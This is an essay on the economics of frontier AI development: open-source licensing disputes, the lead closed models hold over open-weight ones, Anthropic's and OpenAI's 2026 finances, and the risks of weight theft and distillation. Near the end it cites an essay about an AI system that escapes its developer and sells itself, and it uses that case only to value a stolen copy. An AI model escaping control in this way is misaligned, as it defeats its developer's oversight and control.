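In the 2010s many companies stopped running databases on their own machines and began renting them from cloud firms. Amazon began selling hosted versions of Redis, a very fast database, in 2013 and of Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of documents, in 2015. Both programs' licences allowed it to do this without paying. Some Asian cloud firms did the same with MongoDB, another database.

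The companies that wrote most of the code also sold hosting, but they were at a disadvantage because Amazon owned the complement, as did the established medical equipment companies that overtook EMI. Suppose a company that develops a database rents computers from Amazon for $60 a month per customer and spends another $25 per customer on its programmers. It has to charge at least $85. If the same computers cost Amazon $40 to run, Amazon can host the database for $70 and make $30. At that price the developer would lose $15 on each customer, and Amazon would still make $20 on the computers it rents to the developer. Amazon also already has the customer's other business.

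MongoDB was the first of the three to change its licence, in October 2018. The new licence required anyone selling the database as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run the service, which no large cloud firm was likely to do. Three months later Amazon introduced its own database that works with programs written for MongoDB. MongoDB's revenue still grew from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion in the year to January 2025. Most of the revenue in that later year came from its own hosting service, but the company lost $129 million overall.

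Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, adopted similar restrictions in 2021. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it into a free program called OpenSearch. Elastic still more than doubled its revenue over the next four years, and in 2024 it brought back an open source licence as an option.

Redis fared worst. Its owner restricted the licence in March 2024, and within about a week the Linux Foundation, a non-profit group, announced Valkey, a free alternative backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Amazon later priced hosted Valkey 20% to 33% below hosted Redis. In May 2025 Redis, too, restored an open source option.

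A new licence covers only new versions, so the protection it gives depends on how quickly the old version becomes obsolete and whether anyone else can improve it. Redis was comparatively small, and its original licence let companies do almost anything with the code, so others could easily continue developing the old version. MongoDB's original licence was stricter, and anyone continuing the old version would have had to keep that licence. The revenue figures don't prove that the restrictions worked, because demand for hosted databases was rising quickly anyway. They do show that a company that also sells hosting can survive competition from Amazon.

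### What free software is worth to its users

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to estimate the benefit in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). According to The Decoder, they used one dataset of the open source code that goes into companies' products and another of the code that runs on their websites. This let them exclude the many published programs that nobody uses.

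*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) calculates the cost of rewriting widely used open source programs by counting each program's lines of code, estimating the hours needed to write them and multiplying by programmers' wages. Writing every program once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each program it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion. Willison (2025) quotes the paper's conclusion that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source software did not exist.

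The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, but makers couldn't have earned the difference. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it. By this method, it costs $1 million to supply and is worth $2 billion to its users. If it disappeared, one company would write a replacement and sell copies to the others, so they wouldn't each have to write their own. At $1,000 a copy, the seller would take in about $2 million, and a competitor might then charge less. The $2 billion is what users would spend if they could neither share nor buy the program, which is rarely the case.

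Makers of free software can earn very little from it. The volunteers behind OpenSSL, which encrypted traffic for a large part of the web, received about $2,000 a year in donations before a serious flaw made the software famous in 2014. They also earned some money from consulting, but far less than their work saved other people.

The estimates have critics. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, calls the study fundamentally flawed and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored it. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) objects that counting lines of code ignores maintenance, which can go on for decades. Including maintenance would raise the cost of supplying the software, but even a tenfold increase would leave users' theoretical savings at about 200 times that cost.

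### When free release has paid

Most people know about Doom and Red Hat because they succeeded. Välimäki noted in 2003 that many start-ups selling services around free software had already failed. Shares of VA Linux, which sold computers with Linux installed, rose about 700% on their first day of trading in 1999, but the company stopped making computers less than two years later. Much of the industry adopted Docker's free tool for packaging software, but the company had to sell its main business in 2019. Red Hat took 23 years to reach $2 billion in yearly revenue, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat becomes first $2 billion open-source software vendor* (2016), it was the first open source company to do so.

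Companies that sell closed software often fail too, so the failures of companies that give software away don't show that free release is a worse choice. Nobody seems to have good figures comparing the two groups when the companies are otherwise similar. If one free program in a thousand made its owners $1 billion and the rest made nothing, the average would be $1 million per program, but most makers who relied on that average would regret it.

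In the cases where free release paid, the maker controlled something that a copy didn't include, such as the remaining episodes, the copyright or the app store. Free users cost the maker very little, and some of them became customers or attracted other customers. Development was usually cheap, or others shared the cost. Android is the main exception, but Google could pay for it from an existing business.

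Let $N$ be the number of free users, $f$ the fraction who buy something, $m$ the profit on each buyer over time and $C$ the cost of development. The maker recovers its costs if

$$N \times f \times m \ge C.$$

If a developer spent $60 billion on AGI and gave it to a billion people, and 1% of those people bought something from it, it would need $6,000 from each buyer to recover its spending. If 5% bought something, it would need $1,200 from each. Business customers could possibly pay that much, provided that a cloud firm doesn't sell to them first. These figures leave out the cost of serving people who use the system on the developer's own computers, a cost that AI companies with free chatbots have to cover.

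Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives several commercial reasons why AI developers might choose openness. Most leading developers published their methods at the time. Copying an idea takes time, so the first developer to have it may enjoy a short monopoly even after publishing it. The developer may also own a complement that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom compares this to a mining company that invents a way to reach its own buried ore. The company profits even if competitors use the method too, though usually less than if they had to pay for it. Similarly, a software company can give away a program and sell advice on using it.

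Two of his reasons concern staff. Researchers who do original work are better at understanding and using what others discover, so a company may benefit from research it can't keep to itself. Talented researchers, especially young ones, also want to publish so that other employers can see how good they are. A company that lets them publish can hire better people.

These reasons apply less well to publishing a finished AGI. Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and scientific ideas. A competitor that reads about a method still has to pay for the computing to train its own model, but one that downloads the weights can start selling the same system within days, so the developer loses almost all of its head start. A company can also satisfy its researchers by letting them publish papers while it keeps the weights private.

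Bostrom argues that a rule requiring every developer to be open could reduce spending on research, because no company could expect a monopoly. If only one developer chose openness, its competitors could still keep their own work secret, so research would more plausibly speed up. But he cites an economic model in which even one generous developer can slow progress by making it less worthwhile for others to invest.

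He also mentions a way to profit without controlling the system after its release, which is to trade on the knowledge that an important technology is about to appear. A developer planning to publish AGI on Monday could buy shares in chip makers on Friday, if the law allowed it. If it invested $10 billion and the shares rose 20%, it would make $2 billion. To recover $60 billion, it would need to buy $300 billion of shares, and purchases that large would push up the price before the announcement.

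## How long a lead lasts and what leading developers earn

Several groups have measured how long rivals take to catch up with the leading developers. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, outsiders can also check what a leading developer earns in the meantime.

### The lead over open-weight models

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day, it then measures the time since the most recent date on which the world's best model wasn't clearly better than that day's best open model.

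Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up is generous to open models. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch redrew its data at random many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and leading developers don't always release their best models.

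Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, from different data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the trends Mozilla fitted to these estimates, the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can manage tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}\approx1.74$ times as long as open models can.

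For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and Epoch's average has moved slightly the other way.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a much longer gap. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap appeared to be about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used questions that weren't public. On one of those two, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three sets of mathematics problems, the two models were within three points of each other.

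CAISI's estimate of eight months is twice Epoch's, but this doesn't show that the gap is widening, because CAISI used different tests and compared American models with Chinese ones. By July, CAISI's estimate had shrunk to six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that an open model from June was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later figures for narrower abilities. The gap was six to seven months in computer hacking, as of October, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A developer that sells security software may therefore have a longer lead than one that sells help with mathematics.

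*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Customers were also using open models more. Open models handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, but by that August eight of its ten most heavily used models were open-weight, according to Mozilla.

Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) still rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Open models may have taken mostly low-priced work, or demand may have risen fast enough for both to grow. In either case, a rival that can do the same tasks doesn't immediately take the leader's customers.

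### The lead over other closed developers

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. In Epoch's data, Google had the highest-scoring model in November 2025, OpenAI overtook it in December, Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026 and OpenAI passed it again on 5 March. Anthropic was about a point behind when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. These differences are all smaller than the margin of error, so it's safer to call the three companies level. Meta's best model in April scored about the same as Anthropic's from two months earlier.

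These figures cover only models that the developers had released and others had tested. A company could be six months ahead internally without the lead appearing in Epoch's data.

A good model can also sell poorly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and Altman conceded the same day that the company still had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts GPT-6.2's share of spending by customers who connect their own software to a model at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

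### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss, and OpenAI lost far more.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
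| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| The same margin in the second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Operating result without adjustments | $567 million loss | $13.5 billion loss |

Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported by Nolan and Rijo. OpenAI's unadjusted loss comes from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its other figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which attributes them to documents that journalists saw. The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

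Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out the shares it gives to staff as pay and certain charges for charitable giving. A 15% margin on $17.0 billion is about $2.5 billion, so the excluded items must total roughly $3.1 billion. Of that, $2.0 billion was for a programme that matches employees' donations, which leaves about $1.1 billion of pay in shares. It's reasonable to ignore the donations if they won't recur on that scale. Pay in shares is harder to ignore because, although it uses no cash, every new share reduces existing owners' portion of future profits. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of the same kind of pay.

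The adjustment does not remove the cost of computing. Anthropic's operating loss followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and the company blames it mainly on the donations and on $5.0 billion of computing that it had to buy at short notice. The prospectus doesn't give the difference in cost between this computing and the same computing under a long contract. If buying at short notice cost one and a half times as much, Anthropic paid its suppliers about $1.7 billion extra. That is nearly three times what customers gained that quarter from price cuts on new models and contractual discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million.

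Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Most of this was a paper loss on notes that lenders can exchange for shares, because accounting rules make the company record a loss on them as its value rises. But its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra.

Anthropic wants to replace the expensive short-term computing with long contracts, and has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. It has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, well above Anthropic's present revenue. Anthropic would still have to pay if a rival caught up and took half its customers.

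OpenAI is in a weaker position. At the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its plan. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January. It has about $750 billion in computing commitments to the end of the decade and more than $130 billion in cash, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026).

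Together, the two companies lost about $14 billion on $27 billion of revenue in one quarter. Much of their spending goes toward models they haven't released yet, so the loss doesn't prove that they lose money on the models they sell. But for now their investors are paying for part of what users get.

### Falling prices

According to Mozilla, the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 cost roughly 60 times less in 2026 than 45 months earlier. That is equivalent to the price halving about every seven and a half months.

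The price of the best models has held up much better. Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, down from $25 for Opus 4.6 in May. But Anthropic also introduced a more capable line, and charges $50 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Prices can also rise. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla describes this as the first increase in the list price of an open model. If open-weight developers can't afford to keep their prices so low, they will put less pressure on closed developers.

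### What Anthropic's share price implies

Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026), which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends for five years. The company then has to be worth $2.2 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $3.5 trillion, at the end of 2031. If it pays out all its spare profit from then on, and that profit grows by 5% a year, the profit has to start at 5% of $3.5 trillion, or nearly $180 billion a year. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest yearly profits any company has reported.

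PitchBook's June estimate of the revenue needed to justify a $965 billion valuation leads to a similar conclusion. Scaled up in proportion, the estimate is roughly $790 billion to $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, at least ten times Anthropic's current revenue.

Even if Anthropic made a profit of $180 billion a year, users could still get nearly all the gains. If it kept 2.2% of the surplus, as Nordhaus's average innovator did, its models would have to create about $8 trillion of surplus a year to produce that profit, equal to about 7% of current world output. The actual figure is somewhat lower, because part of the $180 billion would be an ordinary return on investment, which Nordhaus didn't count. With a 10% share, $1.8 trillion of surplus would be enough.

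The share price is also an average over very different outcomes. Investors would pay about $2.2 trillion for a 90% chance of a company worth $700 billion and a 10% chance of one worth $16 trillion. A high price therefore shows only that some outcomes would be extremely profitable, not that most investors expect the developer to win. OpenAI's latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, is about 25 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's is similar, at about 27 times, even though OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it brings in.

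### If a model's extra earnings halve every four months

Nordhaus's estimates of a 7% initial share and a 20% annual decline are for ordinary inventions. An AI model probably loses its advantage much faster. Nobody has published a direct measurement, so the following is only an illustration, based on the assumption that the extra earnings from a model halve every four months, about the time open models take to catch up.

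In the formula from the earlier discussion of Nordhaus, the developer's share is

$$\frac{a(r-g)}{r-g+d},$$

where $a$ is the fraction captured at first, $d$ its rate of decline, and $r-g$ the discount rate less growth. Earnings that halve every four months halve three times a year, so $d=3\ln 2\approx2.08$. With $r-g$ at 0.09 as before, the results are as follows.

| Time for extra earnings to halve | Share if the developer captures 7% at first | Share if it captures 50% at first |
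|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 1 year | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| 3.5 years (Nordhaus's estimate) | 2.2% | 15.5% |

Even a developer that captured all the value on the first day would end up with only about 4% of the total if its earnings halved every four months, because most of the value arrives after its advantage has gone.

If a model adds $100 billion a year in value over earlier models and its developer captures half of that at first, the developer would earn about $23 billion over the model's life, almost nine-tenths of it in the first year. With Nordhaus's slower decline, the developer would earn $172 billion.

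### Why new releases help

The formula treats an invention as a single event, but Anthropic and OpenAI release several models a year, and a customer who has stopped paying extra for one model may pay extra for the next.

Suppose the developer in the example releases a new model every four months, and each adds $100 billion a year in value over the one before. Each model earns $23 billion over its life, so the developer takes in about $70 billion a year for as long as it can keep up this pace. Users keep the benefit of every earlier improvement, so their gains accumulate. After five years, the 15 models together add $1.5 trillion a year. The developer's $70 billion is less than 5% of that, and its share keeps falling with each new model.

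Whether this is profitable depends on the cost of each release. If a new model costs $15 billion to develop, the developer makes a profit of $8 billion on each one, or $24 billion a year. If costs then rise 2.4-fold, as the cost of training a leading model has each year since 2016, the next generation costs $36 billion and loses $13 billion, unless it is worth much more to users. Profits are also lower if three developers take turns in the lead, because each has only one leading model a year to sell but may have to pay to develop three.

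A developer can also keep customers after its models have lost their lead. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. This strongly suggests that few large customers are leaving, although almost everyone was buying more AI that year.

Some customers do leave, and a developer that enters its customers' markets to keep more of the profit may lose some of the revenue it already has. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

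A developer whose older models lose value within months depends on its next release being one that customers want, as OpenAI's autumn illustrates. Its revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, when it had popular new models and had cut prices sharply. Insiders blame GPT-6.2 for much of the weakness since then, though the model came out only in mid-November and so can't explain all of the two months without growth.

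### Figures that would favour each view

The thresholds in the last two columns below are rough judgements.

| Figure | Latest | Would favour the developer keeping most | Would favour users, rivals and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over open-weight models | 4 to 8 months | More than a year, including on private tests | Less than two months |
| Lead over other closed developers | Weeks | One company ahead for a year or more | Still weeks |
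| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | 15%, down from 19% | Above 30% for several years | Close to zero |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | $1.72, down from $2.08 | Above $3 | Close to $1 |
| Revenue lost to price cuts and discounts | About 4% in a quarter | Close to nothing | More than 10% in a quarter |

These figures are most informative together. If Anthropic's margin fell while its prices held steady, the money would probably be going to suppliers. If its prices fell faster than the cost of computing, the money would be going to users. Revenue alone can't show which view is right, because it doesn't measure the developer's share of the surplus.

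Even a high margin could have more than one cause. If OpenAI failed to raise the money it needs and stopped cutting prices, Anthropic could charge more without being any further ahead. Its profits would then depend on how many rivals could still afford to compete, and a well-funded new company or an existing one such as Google could bring prices down again. If the margin came instead from a lead built on self-improvement, other developers' best models would be falling further behind with each release even though those developers were still spending heavily.

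## Whether the system can be protected from theft and copying

Open-weight developers take roughly four to eight months to match the best closed models, but a thief who copied the weights could match them the same day. A developer can also lose its exclusivity more gradually, as customers train their own models on its model's answers, staff leave for competitors and rivals work out the same methods. It can also choose to give up exclusivity by publishing the weights.

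| How the developer loses exclusivity | What the copier gains | What the copier still lacks | What protects the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The finished system | Computers to run it, the next model, a lawful way to sell it | Security and criminal law |
| Distillation | Part of the system's ability | The weights, and whatever the answers don't reveal | Limits on access, contract terms |
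| Departing staff | Methods | The computing and data to use them | Secrecy agreements, limits on who knows what |
| Independent rediscovery | Methods, at no legal risk | The months it took to find them | Patents, and moving faster |
| The developer's own release | The finished system, lawfully | Computers to run it, the next model | Licence terms |

### Stolen weights

A model's weights contain the results of all the developer's spending on computing, data and research, and a thief needs little more than computers to use them. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had permanently leaked by then. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed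 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak did its developer obvious commercial harm, and Meta published the next version of LLaMA itself.

A thief who wanted to sell a stolen model would have to do so quickly. If a model's extra earnings halve every four months, only about 35% of them remain after six months. Any large American or European cloud firm that hosted a stolen model would also face a lawsuit. A foreign government that wanted the system for its own spies and soldiers would have neither problem.

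RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and the company's own staff | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
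| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Staff appear at level 3 because they have far less money than a criminal group but much better access. At level 4, the developer keeps the weights on isolated machines and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. This works because a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes at one megabyte a second would take 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Even at level 5, RAND says only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of that kind.

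*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a December report in the Financial Times that put both companies at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" there. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said that neither it nor any other leading developer had good enough security for models as capable as Anthropic's. It said its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or governments using previously unknown software flaws.

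Rosen says better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. These measures could slow development. A 10% slowdown would set a company back about five weeks a year, and the leading closed developers are only weeks apart. If only one company moved to level 4, it might therefore give up its lead to prevent a theft that would lose it few customers, since a spy agency wouldn't compete with it to sell services such as bookkeeping.

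That is a good reason to doubt that developers will reach level 4 or 5 without outside pressure. Nevo also argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't be enough, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their property. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require more of these companies. There is now a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and the think tank IFP wants federal agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A developer that accepted this help would also give the state a foothold in the company.

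### Methods that leave with people

Someone who learns the developer's methods can use them to build several generations of models, given enough computing, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs $2^{12/8}\approx2.8$ times as much computing as the leader. If a training run costs the leader $5 billion, the rival has to spend about $14 billion, so learning the leader's methods would save it about $9 billion. A small company that couldn't afford even the $5 billion run would gain much less, though it could pass the methods on to someone richer.

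Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A researcher can explain some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation. The experts RAND consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit a former employee. In October 2026 people testing Anthropic's defences used weaknesses in other companies' software to get into its Slack, a chat system where researchers discuss their work, though nobody would keep weights there. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this breach the scariest of that month's hacks.

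The developer also can't do much to stop its researchers from leaving. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A researcher can resign and join a rival immediately, provided they don't take any secrets. In practice, secrets are very hard to separate from what a good researcher has learned about which experiments are worth running.

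Rivals may also discover the same methods independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks, and others for years. A developer can hide a subtle training trick for a long time, but some ideas are visible in the product. One is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 the following January. AI that does research would probably shorten the time rivals need to catch up, because each developer's system could search through the same promising ideas.

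### Distillation and the September advisory

A company that distils a rival's model needs a fairly capable model of its own to start with, and it learns only what the answers contain. Still, distillation is cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens, the answers totalled about 32 billion tokens, which would have cost about $800,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million.

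Developers can limit access, look for suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks that direct distillation campaigns may be fairly easy to stop, but that preventing companies from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder. Ordinary customers have legitimate reasons to keep and share the answers they paid for.

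On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The heaviest accusations were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the other three companies were Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and said it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026).

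Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports that the agencies said DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to generate training data for R1, and that its claim to have needed very little computing was therefore false. (DeepSeek's best-known figure, $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of an earlier model, as the company said at the time.) The agencies also said Moonshot had used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model, and a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

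The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to K3. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the American export order, which lasted until 30 June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had other access to Fable 5, it had less than three weeks to collect the model's answers and train on them. That is long enough to improve the last stage of training, but most of K3's ability must have come from earlier work, which may have included distilling other models.

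Some evidence of distillation comes from China. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Chinese models to drop their usual answers about who made them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This is suggestive, but the web is full of text copied from ChatGPT and Claude, so a model might pick up the wrong name without distillation.

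China's commerce ministry replied to the advisory the next day, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Beijing has also warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. In July, the ministry had already answered similar accusations about Kimi K3, flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* presents that statement in English. Companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the American complaint is about distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms.

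It is less clear how much distillation has helped. The agencies' phrase "critical core" implies it was central to the companies' progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better methods, including distillation. The public evidence suggests distillation was one factor among several. Moonshot had little time with Fable 5, and Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. But a few good answers can be valuable if they show how a model reasons, because reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop.

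Developers that stopped distillation could expect a much longer lead if it were the main reason Chinese models are so close behind, but might gain only a month or two if it is one factor among several.

### What the law covers

A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Developers have to rely on older laws, each of which covers only part of what they want to protect.

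Patents are the only one of these protections that can stop a rival from using a method it discovered independently. But the developer has to publish the method to get a patent, and would struggle to tell whether a rival was using it inside a private data centre. American courts have also been strict about what qualifies. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents on applying ordinary machine learning to television schedules. A new training technique has a better chance, but weights are hard to patent because they are a long list of numbers.

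Copyright protects the code that a developer's staff write. Whether it protects a model's weights is doubtful, because an automated process sets them and American law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). For the same reason, most of a model's answers probably have no copyright, and developers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist in them. The closest precedent for distillation is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), in which a judge ruled against a start-up that had trained a competing legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of cases. Human editors had written those summaries, so the ruling, which Ross appealed, may not help an AI company.

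AI developers are also in an awkward position when they complain that others train on their work. In June 2025 Anthropic persuaded a judge that training Claude on books it had bought was fair use, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

Trade secret law suits weights best. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and someone who steals it can go to prison. But American law explicitly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works. A company accused of distillation would argue that it had only reverse engineered the model. The developer could cite *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote,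 but in 2024 an appeals court upheld a finding that taking so many this way was misappropriation.

Suing a rival that hires away staff is difficult too. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to get its secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because xAI's allegations were mostly about the engineers and included too little about OpenAI's own conduct. She let xAI amend its complaint.

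OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers by contract from using answers to build competing models. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it may not reach a company that buys the answers from a customer. In 2024 a federal judge also dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collected X users' posts. He thought X was using its terms to create a private version of copyright over material it didn't own. If the copier's assets are in China, a developer that won in California would still have to collect the money there.

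### When a copy competes with its maker

If security and the law both fail, a thief could sell a copy of the system to a competitor. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, an essay by Mark Xu based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, estimates what a stolen copy would be worth to that competitor. The essay is about an AI system that escapes and sells itself, but the arithmetic is the same if a human thief sells it.

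A company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to build AGI. A monopoly on the system is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion. Then a second company, Beta, gets the weights. Competition lowers prices and halves the total profit, and Beta takes between 10% and 50% of the market. Beta might do badly if customers are loyal to Alpha, distrust a stolen system or fear legal trouble. It might do well if it is in a country that Alpha can't sell to, or already owns robots or chip factories.

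Let $M$ be the value of the monopoly, $h$ the fraction of profit that survives competition and $b$ Beta's share of the market. Beta earns $bhM$ and Alpha earns $(1-b)hM$. The results below are for $h = 1/2$.

| Value of the monopoly | Beta's market share | Beta's profit | Alpha's profit | Alpha's profit after the $1 trillion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $50 billion | $450 billion | $550 billion loss |
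| $1 trillion | 50% | $250 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion loss |
| $3 trillion | 10% | $150 billion | $1.35 trillion | $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | 50% | $750 billion | $750 billion | $250 billion loss |

Xu estimates that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The upper figure seems to leave out the halving of profits, and should be $750 billion. Either way, the weights are worth a large fraction of what they cost to create. Alpha loses between 55% and 75% of its monopoly profit and recovers its costs only if the monopoly was very valuable and Beta stays small. If the monopoly was worth $3 trillion, Beta's market share has to be below one third.

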